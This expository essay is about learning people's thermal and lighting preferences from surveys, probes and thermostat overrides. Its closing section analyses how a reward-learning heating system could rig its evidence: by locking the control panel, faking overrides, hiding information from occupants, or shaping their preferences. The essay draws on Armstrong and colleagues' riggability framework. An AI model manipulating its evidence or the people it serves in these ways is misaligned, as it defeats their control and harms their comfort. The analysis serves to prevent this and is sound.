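A system can also leave the temperature alone and choose only when to ask. Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, using real people's answers in a simulated building. The answers came from their earlier experiment, in which 58 people, in groups of five or six, each spent a day in a test room in Singapore. Every half hour, the researchers changed the air speed and the temperature, which ranged from 24 to 28 °C, in random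 order. Participants reported three times in each half hour, on a watch or in an online survey, whether they wanted it cooler, warmer or unchanged. This produced 1,563 usable answers, about 27 per person.

At each step, the simulation picked six people and looked up the answers they had given in conditions close to those in the simulated room. Several classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data, predicted each answer. Where they disagreed most, the system revealed the stored answer, which simulated asking the person. It then updated its model of everyone's comfort and chose the next temperature.

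With this method, the system needed 69% of the answers to predict comfort as well as a system that collected them all, which would mean interrupting each person for about 19 answers instead of 27. The method did not reduce discomfort in the test room, because people had already sat through every combination of heat and air speed, chosen at random. It also did not learn sooner, since both systems took more than five weeks to reach the same final setting of 27.9 °C. During the first week, the chosen temperature swung between 24.5 and 28 °C.

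In the simulation, the system that asked less cut cooling energy by 4.6% compared with a fixed setting of 27 °C and a fast fan, while the system that asked everyone cut it by 3.5%. The difference arose only in the early weeks, when the system with fewer answers tended to keep rooms warmer. In that period, it was predicted to keep 98.3% of occupants comfortable, compared with 99.5% for the system that asked everyone. The extra saving therefore probably reflects a poorer early estimate of what people wanted, and no real occupants tested whether the warmer rooms were acceptable.

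### Learning from the thermostat

People at home may adjust a thermostat without being asked, though few would answer a questionnaire every half hour. In one computer simulation, a reinforcement learner used only these manual overrides. It imitated how simulated occupants used their thermostats and quickly learned their preferences with very few exploratory changes. The amount of energy it saved depended on what the occupants preferred and how erratically they adjusted the thermostat.

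Overrides indicate comfort less precisely than a direct measure does. Korkusuz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, trained one system on the predicted mean vote and another on a simulated person's use of the thermostat. The first kept the predicted vote within 0.2 of neutral, and the second within 0.6. Awalgaonkar and colleagues equate one point on this kind of scale with about 3 °C, so the second system could be nearly 2 °C off in either direction. That much error would make it hard to determine whether someone would mind a drop of half a degree overnight.

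A trial in an occupied academic building in Ottawa is the clearest example of a real probe. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* summarises the trial, which was published in the journal *Energy & Buildings* in 2026. The system made small changes to the temperature setting and recorded whether anyone overrode them. A bandit algorithm compared the settings over time, counting a win when energy use fell without an override and a loss when someone overrode the setting. In one zone, where people accepted a slightly cooler room in winter, the system cut energy use by up to 12.7%. In another, where people preferred more warmth, it kept the room warmer.

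The founder of BrainBox AI, which sells building controls, co-wrote the paper, and the company also supported the earlier simulation. The paper's summary omits the number of occupants, changes and overrides, and whether people knew about the test. The system intervenes by lowering the temperature to see who objects, though the summary describes the method as "just observation".

This algorithm's scoring is also a problem. Suppose a similar system in the heating example gains 1 point for each day at 20 °C without an override and loses 1 point for each day with one. The cool type overrides 10% of the time, so the system averages 0.8 points a day with them. The warm type overrides 80% of the time, so the average is −0.6. Someone who has never found the dial never overrides, so the system gains a full point every day and would rate 20 °C as more suitable for them than for a person who likes it.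 The West Lafayette formula gives no weight to a satisfied answer, which wastes evidence. Counting silence as a success is worse, as the example of SafeOpt and the occupant who can't work the dial showed.

### When nobody touches the dial

Experiments with default temperatures suggest that people can leave a thermostat alone for reasons other than comfort. *Nudgeable, to a degree* describes a trial in university residence halls that changed the temperature the thermostats returned to. Every version of the change affected the room settings. The main reasons seem to have been the effort of repeatedly changing the thermostat, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how it worked. Some residents kept the default because they thought they couldn't change it. On average, residents felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment, but that doesn't show that those who left the thermostat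 alone were comfortable.

Another experiment randomly varied the default setting on office thermostats in an OECD building over six weeks in winter. Each 1 °C cut in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. If the same held in the flat, lowering the default from 21.5 to 20 °C would lower the final setting by nearly 0.6 °C. A system that took the final setting as the occupant's preference would partly be measuring the effect of its own change.

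Comfy, an app for office workers, combined a change of this kind with a way to object. It first widened the range within which the building let the temperature drift, then learned from people's requests for warmer or cooler air. Widening the range is a probe, but it also saves energy before the system has learned anything. If nobody asks for a change, the wider range stays. This works well if everybody uses the app, but people who don't use it have no say, and in a shared space they get whatever temperature their colleagues request.

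A building manager might want a wide range because it saves more energy. Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite figures from Ghahramani and coauthors in which choosing the best setting each day within 1 °C of 22.5 °C saved 7.5% of energy compared with a fixed setting, while a range of 2 °C saved 12.7% and 3 °C saved 16.4%. On the squared measure of discomfort in the heating example, someone whose ideal is 22.5 °C would have up to 1, 4 or 9 units of discomfort a day at these ranges. Widening the range from 2 °C to 3 °C therefore saves another 3.7 percentage points of energy but could add 5 units of discomfort a day, so a manager who looks only at the energy bill will tend to widen the range too far.

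### Lighting

Light is easier to test than heat because it changes at once. Someone can see two settings within a minute and say which is better. According to Awalgaonkar and colleagues, two earlier studies of visual preferences in private offices used comparisons of this kind. A common response model for comparisons is

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \Phi\left(\frac{u(x) - u(x')}{s}\right),$$

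where $s$ measures how inconsistent the person's choices are. If two settings are equally good, each wins half the time. If one is better by $s$, it wins about 84% of the time.

A single comparison only narrows the range in which a person's preferred light level could lie. Suppose someone prefers 300 lux on their desk to 500 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). If their preference has a single peak, the peak must be below 500 lux, but it could be on either side of 300. If they also prefer 300 lux to 100, the peak must be above 100. In *Efficient learning of personalized visual preferences in daylit offices*, Xiong, Awalgaonkar and colleagues (2020) describe an online method, which keeps learning as answers arrive. It is designed to use as little data as possible and to show how uncertain its estimates are.

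Preferences about blinds are harder to learn than preferences about lamps because daylight changes. The same position of the blinds can let in very different amounts of light at ten o'clock and at noon, so learning that someone likes their blinds half closed may not help much. The system has to learn which light conditions the person likes and then work out which position produces them. If a cloud passes while the person is comparing two positions, their choice may partly reflect the change in weather.

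A system can instead learn from how people use their lights. In 2019, June Young Park and coauthors tested LightLearn, a reinforcement-learning controller, in five real offices for eight weeks. It adapted its settings to each occupant's behaviour and the light in the room. Participants reported slightly better lighting than before, and the researchers found that LightLearn balanced comfort and energy better than controls based on a timetable or on occupancy alone. This is some of the better evidence that a system can learn a comfort preference while people work, though five offices are too few to show how often it would fail.

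A lighting mistake is usually mild, because the occupant notices it immediately and can undo it with a switch. A system can't learn as fast with heating, because if it changes the setting every few minutes, the occupant may be responding to a room that hasn't yet reached the new temperature.

### Probes, energy and discomfort

The table compares the main tests. Only three of them changed conditions for real people while the system was learning.

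| Study | Whose responses | What the system changed | What counted as a response | How much evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awalgaonkar and colleagues | Six real office workers, who knew the temperature would change | Room temperature | Answers to a question every half hour | 5 to 8 answers for four people, 10 for the others | A preferred temperature for four people and a wide range for two; no energy figures |
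| Tekler and colleagues | Stored answers from 58 real people, in a simulated building | Which answers it collected, and the simulated temperature | Stored comfort votes | 69% of the answers; over five weeks to settle | 4.6% less cooling energy; 98.3% predicted to be comfortable |
| Korkusuz | A simulated person | Simulated temperature | Simulated thermostat use | Not comparable | Predicted vote within 0.6 of neutral |
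| Ottawa trial, from BrainBox AI | Real occupants; number and notice not given | Temperature setting, in small steps | Overrides | Not given | Up to 12.7% less energy in one zone |
| LightLearn | Occupants of five real offices | Lighting | Use of the lights | Eight weeks | Lighting rated slightly better |

The results from West Lafayette suggest that finding one person's preferred temperature takes two and a half to four hours, if the person has a clear preference and answers a question every half hour. Awalgaonkar and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure each season because preferences change, which would mean 20 to 32 questions a year for such a person. Systems that rely on people to speak up may need much longer. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings*, for example, uses about 19 months of complaints from a large open-plan office,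 although its task was to find settings for many people rather than one.

People were often uncomfortable while the system learned their preferences. Across the six people's sessions, 21 of the 52 answers asked for a warmer or cooler room. Whether a session was less comfortable than leaving the room at the usual 22.5 °C depended on how well that temperature suited the person. The first participant's estimated ideal was 24 °C, and the system tried 21, 23.5, 26 and 24.5 °C before holding the room at 24 °C. Their discomfort on the squared measure averaged 1.9 over the session, slightly less than the 2.25 they would have had at a constant 22.5 °C. The second participant's ideal was 22.5 °C, so a constant 22.5 °C would have caused them no discomfort, but their session averaged about 0.5. A system could reduce this added discomfort by asking whether anything is wrong before it changes the temperature.

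The energy figures are harder to interpret because most of these systems were trying to save energy while they learned. In Ottawa, a low-energy setting counted as a success if nobody overrode it. Tekler and colleagues' system chose the warmest temperature that the largest number of people were predicted to find comfortable, which in Singapore also uses the least energy. Neither figure measures how much energy a system would save if it gave people the temperature they liked best. For someone who likes a warm room in winter, such a system would probably use more energy.

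Prices can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Alan, Shann and colleagues gave 30 British households smart thermostats that responded to their heating preferences and to real-time prices for a month. People understood the thermostats differently and used them to respond to prices in different ways. Someone who turns the heating down when the price rises may still prefer a warm room. The system has learned how much warmth they will give up to save money, which is useful, but it shouldn't assume they would choose the same temperature if the price fell.

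Some field experiments with smart heating don't settle these questions because they were designed to measure something else. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) used four field experiments to estimate how much energy a learning thermostat could save. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) compared two ways of controlling heating and cooling in homes. A lower bill is good evidence that a controller saves energy, but it doesn't show whether the controller has learned what the occupant likes.

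A better design would first estimate how comfortable the occupant is at each temperature, ignoring energy, and only then choose the setting that uses the least energy among those they would find about as comfortable as their favourite. In West Lafayette, one participant was satisfied at every temperature the system tried from 21 to 23 °C, so it could save energy in winter by holding 21 °C. The participant with a peak at 24 °C asked for more warmth even at 23.5 °C, so saving energy would make them less comfortable, and the system should ask before doing so.

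## Interpreting how the person responds

The office workers in West Lafayette told the system when they wanted more warmth. A home system can usually observe only whether the occupant overrides it, and it relies on its response model to infer preferences from that. If the model is wrong, a probe can leave the occupant worse off than if the system had not probed.

### Three silent days

Under the response model used so far in the heating example, the warm type turns the heating up on 80% of days at 20 °C and the cool type on 10%. Suppose the first figure should be 30%, because people who like warmth often put on a jumper instead. The system tries 20 °C on three days, and the occupant never touches the dial.

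To combine the three days, the system assumes that they are independent once it knows the occupant's type. In other words, what a warm type does on Monday has no bearing on what they do on Tuesday. The probability of three silent days is then the daily probability of silence multiplied by itself three times. Starting from even odds, the system calculates

$$P(\text{warm}\mid\text{3 silent days}) = \frac{0.2^3}{0.2^3 + 0.9^3} = \frac{0.008}{0.737} \approx 0.011,$$

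but with the correct override rate the answer is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.9^3} = \frac{0.343}{1.072} \approx 0.32.$$

The system is 99% sure that the occupant likes a cool room, when there is still almost a one-in-three chance that they like a warm one. It sets the room to 20.0 °C and expects about 0.1 units of discomfort a day. The correct expectation at that setting is 2.8, which is more than the 2.25 it would have had by staying at 21.5 °C and learning nothing. (A jumper may make the cold easier to bear, which would lower this figure, but the system can't tell that from silence.)

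The error also affects whether to probe at all. If the warm type overrides on 30% of cool days, one day at 20 °C reduces later discomfort by only 0.14 a day instead of 1.11. The probe is then worthwhile only if more than 16 days remain, compared with three in the original calculation.

The days may not be independent even when the daily rate is right. Suppose the 30% is an average in which three in eight people who like warmth use the dial on 80% of cool days and the rest never touch it. The probability that someone who likes warmth leaves the dial alone for three days is then about 0.63 instead of 0.34, and the chance that this occupant likes warmth is 46%. If someone never touches the dial, the second and third days without a change add no evidence to the first.

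### When the dial is missing, unknown or broken

Many people don't know how their thermostat works, or don't have one. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) studied the thermostats in a university building over 21 months. Of the people surveyed or interviewed, 74% knew that a slider adjusted the temperature, and 36% knew about the button that turned the system on at night and at weekends. Many of the building's users were computer scientists, so these figures may be higher than in other offices.

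Some rooms had no thermostat because one device served several offices. One person had decided that their thermostat did nothing: "On the days it was too cold it stayed too cold." Others brought in space heaters, and someone taped a folder to the ceiling to deflect the cold air. These people were clearly uncomfortable, but a record of the slider wouldn't have shown it.

They may also have been right about the slider, which by default changed the setting by at most 1 °F (about 0.6 °C) in either direction. Where people used it most, it could change the setting by about 4 °C either way. People may use a control more when it works. But managers had widened the range in response to complaints, so the people who used the slider most could just have been those who complained most.

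The record can also contain overrides that nobody made. Some faulty thermostats in the building logged frequent changes in the middle of the night, and one logged an impossible jump of 12 °F. A home system should therefore ignore changes that happen when the home is empty or that exceed what the dial allows.

Someone who doesn't know about a control will usually have no history of using it, even on days when almost anyone would have wanted a change. A short history is much weaker evidence that the person doesn't know about the control, because in 81% of the office zones people adjusted the temperature or switched the system on fewer than five times a month.

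### Overrides with other causes

An override at least shows that someone wanted something, but it may not have been a warmer room. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2024), Pathak, Kang and colleagues asked adults in 20 American homes why they had done things that affected their comfort. They sent short surveys to participants' phones after someone adjusted the thermostat and at random times.

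In autumn 2023, the researchers collected 528 responses, of which 220 included a reason. In 118 of these, the person was reacting to being too hot or too cold. Almost half of the 220 reasons were at least partly about something else, such as the weather outside (36), another person (19) or routine (18). One person's only explanation was "Wife". Someone else had come in hot from a walk, so their response is little evidence of the temperature they like when sitting down.

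The reasons were for adjusting windows, blinds, fans and clothing as well as thermostats, so they don't show what share of overrides had other causes. The paper's abstract and results are also inconsistent about whether people were more or less likely to report changing their clothes or activity around the time of a thermostat change. The study is good evidence that mixed motives are common, but a designer couldn't use its numbers in a response model.

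Only one response mentioned cost. Cost probably matters more than this suggests, because if someone leaves the heating alone to save money, the survey wouldn't ask them why.

Overrides are also hard to predict. Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner (2020), in *Exploring smart thermostat users' schedule override behaviors and the energy consequences*, hoped to find that people overrode each thermostat under similar conditions. Huchuk said in an interview for ASHRAE Journal, *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), that the conditions varied surprisingly widely and that most thermostats provided few examples. In a case study described in *CityLearn v2* (2024), 7 of 20 occupants turned the temperature up at times that didn't correlate with any environmental variable. These findings don't explain why, but they make it doubtful that one fixed probability can describe how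 someone responds to every cool day. A new system would also have few overrides to learn a better model from.

How quickly a person overrides a change can hint at why they did it. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed data from 27,764 smart thermostats. People corrected larger discomforts faster. Half of those who changed the setting by 2 °F did so within about 30 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for changes of 8 °F. But in single-occupant homes, 24% of manual changes came within ten minutes of the previous change, probably before the room felt much different. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people had seen or heard the thermostat change, or had expected it to. If someone overrides a lower setting before the room has cooled, they may be objecting to the number on the display.

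More than half of the manual thermostat changes replaced a setting the same household had chosen, so they weren't corrections of the automatic schedule. About 20% of users made several changes in a row, which fits the common mistaken belief that a higher setting heats the room faster. An occupant who turns the dial to 26 °C may want to reach 23 °C sooner, so the setting in place two hours later is a better guide to what they like.

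Overrides at the same time every evening suggest a routine, such as going to bed. Settings that alternate between high and low may come from two people. In one shared office in the university building, two occupants who wanted different temperatures changed the setting several times a day. A system that assumed a single user would have attributed these changes to one person with inconsistent preferences.

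Kane and Sharma found that people in single-occupant homes waited about as long before overriding the thermostat as people in the whole dataset, and concluded that social factors have little effect. That conclusion seems too strong, since two people could disagree about the temperature and still respond as quickly as someone living alone.

### Adaptation and carry-over

How someone responds to 20 °C today may depend on what the room was like yesterday, which would break the independence assumption. The dissertation *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* concludes that discomfort builds up over time and that this influences when people use the thermostat. Discomfort from one cool day could therefore make an override more likely on the next, and that override would partly be a response to the first day. A cool day can also make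 a later override less likely, because someone who found a jumper on Monday will probably wear it again on Tuesday.

People also adapt within a day. Kane and Sharma cite experiments in which people had fully adjusted to a new temperature after two hours. An occupant who leaves the dial alone all afternoon may have been cold for the first hour and then stopped noticing. (If they come to prefer cool rooms permanently, the probe has changed what they want, which is a separate problem.)

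The length of the probe matters too. In a Massachusetts programme that cut electricity use at peak times, 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event, and up to 30% did so for an eight-hour one. If people overrode or opted out at a constant hourly rate, 10% in three hours would become about 25% in eight, so the extra time alone could explain most of the difference. Accumulated discomfort may explain the rest, though the events could have differed in other ways.

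This affects the four-hour probe that limits discomfort by ending automatically. If a warm type has an 80% chance of overriding over 16 waking hours, they have only a 33% chance of doing so over four hours, assuming a constant rate. If the person doesn't override during the four-hour probe, the system should lower its probability that they are the warm type from 50% to about 41%. A system that used the full-day figures would lower it to 18%.

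To detect carry-over, the system can compare the first day of each cool spell with the second. If the occupant overrides much more or much less often on second days, the days aren't independent. Two or three probes won't provide enough data for this comparison, so the system needs to space its probes out from the start.

### The Hawthorne lighting experiments

People may also respond to being studied, regardless of the temperature. In the best-known example, engineers at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, varied the lighting from 1924 to 1927 to see whether brighter rooms made workers more productive. According to the textbooks, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer. The idea that people work harder because they know someone is studying them became known as the Hawthorne effect.

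Nobody had formally analysed the Hawthorne data, which most experts thought no longer existed. Levitt and List found the data and concluded in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional". Their 2009 working paper gives the details.

The factory's lamps originally provided about 43 lux. Over the first two years, the experimenters tried levels up to about 390 lux. They then moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows, gradually lowered the light from about 124 lux to 15, kept it there for a single day, and raised it again.

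The experimenters made every change on a Monday, because staff needed Sunday to alter the lamps. Output rose sharply on those Mondays compared with the days before, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, partly because Saturday's output was always very low.

Seasonal changes in output were also easy to mistake for responses to the experiments. Output fell when the experiments stopped for the first summer, which could suggest that the workers lost interest once nobody was studying them. It fell again the next summer in all three departments, including two where the experiments had ended more than a year earlier. In the second round, the experimenters changed the light in only one department. Its output peaked at around 20% above the starting level, but output in the other two also rose substantially.

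Levitt and List still found some possible effects of being studied. Output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, even after they allowed for the amount of light, the weather and long-term trends, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same department and month. They also reasoned that workers who were responding to the experimenters should react more to lamps than to sunlight, since the experimenters controlled only the lamps and told the workers about each change. Output did respond more to the lamps, but a typical change in lamplight raised it by less than 1%, and Levitt and List consider this weak evidence.

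Izawa, French and Hedge (2011), in *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, analysed records from a different archive. They found an effect of lighting in the first part of the first experiment, but the later parts and the other two experiments didn't confirm it. They judged all three experiments seriously flawed.

The Hawthorne data are therefore evidence of how easily a fixed schedule can make an effect appear where there is none. A heating system that always tested lower temperatures on Mondays could mistake what an occupant usually does on Mondays for a response to the cold. The data don't show that people always behave differently when someone studies them.

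An occupant may still behave differently because they know about the probes. Getting consent in advance lets the system keep the day of each probe secret, but the occupant knows which weeks the probes will happen in. If they use the dial more often at 21.5 °C during those weeks than they did before, knowing about the probes is probably affecting their behavior.

### People who teach the system

As Dragan noted, people exaggerate when they know a robot is learning from them. They may do this to help it learn. An occupant who likes 23 °C might turn the dial to 25 °C to show that they like it warm. A system that treats 25 °C as their preferred temperature will make the room too warm.

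*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a machine can account for a person's attempts to teach it. It compares a *literal* robot, which assumes people act as they would if working alone, with a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. The paper calls a person who does this *pedagogic*.

In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone working alone on A would place the first block at the side, while someone working alone on B would do so half the time. Suppose the person places a block at the side. If the literal robot's prior probability for A was $b$, it is now

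$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot still rates B as more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person places the first block on top instead, they rule out A themselves, so they can't get shape A either way.

The pragmatic robot predicts what someone would do if they expected a literal robot to respond. A person who wanted B would put their block on top, because that removes all doubt. A person who wanted A would put it at the side, since the literal robot might then occasionally place its block correctly. So if the block is at the side, the pragmatic robot infers that the person wants A, even if A seemed very unlikely at first.

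Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Turning up a dial roughly meets the second condition, because someone who likes warmth gets a warmer room by doing it. Their proof assumes the person is perfectly rational, and they report no trials with people.

Other researchers doubt that robots should reason this way, because the reasoning depends on people actually teaching them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good answer for the blocks, but a pragmatic heating system would also infer more from an occupant's silence.

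Suppose the system assumes that an occupant who is teaching it would override on 95% of cool days if they liked warmth and on 2% if they didn't. One cool day without an override then lowers the probability that they like warmth from 50% to 5%. If the occupant isn't teaching and the true rates are 30% and 10%, the correct figure is 44%. A system should therefore assume that someone is teaching it only if they know it learns from their use of the dial, and even then it shouldn't treat the lack of an override as deliberate teaching.

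### People who mislead the system

People can also misreport what they want to gain something. Kane and Sharma mention that when an electricity company plans to lower thermostats at peak times, some customers may raise theirs beforehand. If the company lowers the setting by 2 °C, someone who wants 21 °C can set 23 °C in advance and still get 21 °C. A system learning from the thermostat would conclude that they like 23 °C.

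Shared homes can create the same incentive. If one person likes 20 °C and another likes 23 °C, a system that averages their requests will choose 21.5 °C. The second person can get 23 °C by asking for 26 °C, but if the first person then asks for 17 °C, the temperature returns to 21.5 °C. A person may be exaggerating if they suddenly change the setting shortly before a known event, or if their requests grow more extreme after a housemate's.

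An occupant who lives alone has little reason to mislead a system designed only to make them comfortable, because a false answer would make their room less comfortable. They do have a reason when the system also serves someone else, such as a housemate or an energy company. The system should then give more weight to settings that people choose when nothing else depends on the choice.

### Reducing the errors

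The system should first choose at random which days to probe, then compare them with ordinary days. Turning the heating up on 30% of days at 20 °C looks like a response to the cold, but much less so if the occupant also turns it up on 25% of days at 21.5 °C. Randomisation would have prevented the confusion over Mondays at Hawthorne. It works less well with few probes, because too many of them may fall on unusual days by chance. For example, if someone works from home one day a week, two random probes in four weeks have a 27% chance of including at least one such day.

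Next, it should return to the ordinary temperature between probes. Two hours may be enough for the occupant's body to adjust, but they may keep the jumper on until bedtime, so a full day or more is safer. However, under the original model, the best setting after one silent day is 20.5 °C, so waiting for a day at 21.5 °C would add about 0.9 units to the expected discomfort. That estimate relies on the response model the system is trying to check.

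The system should also repeat the probes in both directions. If the occupant leaves the dial alone at 20 °C, the system can try 23 °C, where the cool type should turn it down on 80% of days and the warm type on 10%. Someone who responds to only one of the changes has shown a preference. If they leave the dial alone at both temperatures, the probability that they are the warm type returns to 50%, because each type had an 18% chance of doing this. They might be comfortable at either temperature, or might never use the dial. If they reverse every change, they may just dislike the system interfering.

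A follow-up question can distinguish between some of these explanations. Pathak and colleagues designed follow-ups that took less than ten seconds and included an open question about the reason for any change. They sent no more than eight a week and none within 15 minutes of someone arriving home. A heating system could ask "Were you cold, or was it something else?" soon after an override, while the occupant still remembers.

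The system should also ask at a few random times, as Pathak and colleagues did, because asking only after overrides misses people who never make any. Thermostat data are a poor substitute for asking. Bassett used such data in *Capacity of Smart Thermostat Data to Identify Thermal Discomfort* to predict whether people wanted a different temperature, and the predictions were fairly inaccurate. Comments can also reveal faults, as in the university building, where they helped the manager discover broken sensors and thermostats that computers were blocking.

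Finally, the system should account for the possibility that its response model is wrong. The table starts from even odds and shows the result of updating on three silent days at 20 °C under different models.

| Response model | Probability that the occupant likes warmth | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Warm type overrides on 80% of days, cool type on 10% | 1.1% | 20.0 °C |
| Warm type on 30%, cool type on 10% | 32% | 21.0 °C |
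| Warm type on either 80% or 30%, equally likely; cool type on 10% | 19% | 20.6 °C |
| 80% and 10%, but one person in four never uses the dial | 24% | 20.7 °C |

The model in the third row treats the warm type's override rate as uncertain, which is enough to keep it from becoming almost certain that the occupant likes a cool room. The fourth row uses roughly the share of people in the university building who didn't know about the slider. After three silent days, that model gives a 47% chance that the occupant never uses the dial. If the silence continued for ten days, this would rise to 66%, and the probability that the occupant likes warmth would go back up to 33%. The original model would only become more certain that the occupant likes a cool room.

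The extra possibility also makes it clearer when to stop probing. Under the model in the fourth row, the chance that the occupant never uses the dial rises to 65% after one silent day at 20 °C and another at 23 °C. Further probes would then probably make the occupant uncomfortable without revealing much, so the system should stop and ask.

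## Preventing the system from steering the answer

A system can reach a wrong conclusion by accident because its response model is wrong, but it can also do so because the wrong conclusion improves its score on its own objective. Suppose a landlord installs a heating system that earns points for saving energy and for comfort. If the system concludes that the occupant likes a cool room, it can save energy without losing any comfort points.

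The system could reach the conclusion that the occupant likes a cool room by biasing the evidence, for instance by disabling the dial before a cool day. It could also hide something from the occupant, such as the real temperature, or keep the room cool until the occupant comes to like it. These failures need different remedies, partly because in the last case the system's belief about the occupant ends up being true.

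### Biasing the evidence

In the heating example, an honest day at 20 °C leaves the probability of the warm type unchanged on average:

$$0.45 \times 0.89 + 0.55 \times 0.18 \approx 0.50.$$

The system can't predict which way the probe will move its belief. But if it locks the control panel before the cool day and still interprets the lack of an override as it would with a working panel, the probability it assigns to the warm type is certain to fall to 0.18, whoever lives in the flat, because nobody can override the setting.

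The best setting is 20 + 3p, so an honest probe also leaves the average later temperature at 21.5 °C. After the lock, it is 20.5 °C every time. A system that earns points for saving energy can therefore use the lock to lower the temperature by nearly a degree, while honest probing gains it nothing on average. The system would also expect only 1.34 units of discomfort a day at the new setting, but the correct figure is 3.16, compared with 2.25 if it had never probed.

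Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call this kind of learning process *riggable*. In their notation, a history $h_n$ is everything the system has done and observed by the end, and a learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability based on that history. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is $e_\rho(h_n)$. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history $h_m$,

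$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e_\rho(h_n) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi.$$

A process is riggable if the system's actions can change the conclusion it should expect to reach. In the flat, the expected probability is 0.50 whether the system probes honestly or doesn't probe, but 0.18 if it locks the panel, so the process is riggable.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, and the system must learn about it only by learning those facts:

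$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour.

In the main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child's choice of parent doesn't affect, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But it is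 still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the outcome depends on which one the child asks.

A riggable process can make a system act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, for a total reward of 9, even though asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would produce a guaranteed loss like this.

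Riggability can also stop a system from learning at all. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 because it still considered both careers equally likely. It got −0.1 by the correct reward function, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process got 0.9. A heating system that expects to learn that the occupant likes warmth would have a similar reason never to test the occupant's preference.

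Being unriggable isn't enough, though. Suppose the system can put the panel into a faulty mode that records an override on 45% of days, whatever the occupant does. The probability of the warm type then rises to 0.89 or falls to 0.18 exactly as often as it would after a probe with a working panel, and the average is still 0.50. But the system has learned nothing about the occupant. It would predict 1.14 units of discomfort a day afterwards, when the true figure is 3.36. A system rewarded for certainty, like the tutor that insisted on hands-on activities, would gain from breaking the panel.

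### Whether informative questions manipulate people

A system that understood the lock would gain nothing from it, because both types leave a locked panel alone. Silence would be equally likely under each, so the belief would stay at 0.50. In online debates about riggability, one commenter argued that a properly Bayesian system therefore can't manipulate its own evidence. On this argument, the system will discount evidence it has manufactured if its model includes the effects of its actions, and otherwise has no reason to manufacture any. The commenter allowed two exceptions, in which designers write the updating rule directly or use a model where preferences depend on what the system does, but thought neither was likely.

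In practice, designers seem quite likely to write the rule directly. The algorithm in the Ottawa trial used such a rule, counting a success when energy use fell without an override. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need to understand the lock either, only to discover that disabling the panel raises its score.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a system manipulates people by choosing the questions with the highest value of information. A critic imagined a series of questions that led someone to agree to a lobotomy and permanent drugged pleasure. The critic thought the system would have a reason to look for such a series, because that conclusion would greatly change what the system did. A defender replied that a question has little value of information if the system can predict the answer. The defender added that the system ought to ask if it is unsure whether someone wants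 this, and that if it is confidently wrong, the failure happened before it asked anything.

A system that uses a person's answers only as evidence of their preferences has no incentive to steer those answers. It gains one if an answer also counts as permission. Suppose a "yes" to "Shall I keep the room at 20 °C?" lets the system do so regardless of its estimate of what the person prefers. The system then has an incentive to choose the wording and the moment most likely to produce a yes, even if the answer provides no information about the person's preferences. People also form new preferences while answering, and nobody can cleanly separate this from reporting the ones they already had. This is a serious problem, but no rule about evidence can prevent changes in what people want.

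When a decision depends on a threshold, a system can have the wrong reason to run even an unbiased probe. Suppose the landlord allows 20 °C whenever the probability that the occupant is the warm type is below 0.2. Without a probe, the system has to hold 21.5 °C. Using a cool day as a probe has a 55% chance of lowering the probability to 0.18. The system would therefore have an incentive to run the probe even if the occupant were leaving too soon to benefit.

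### Hiding information from the person

A system that fully shares the occupant's goals can still have a reason to hide things from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistance game in which the person and the assistant each see only part of what is going on. The assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if it could have shown them more without changing its effect on the world or the immediate reward.

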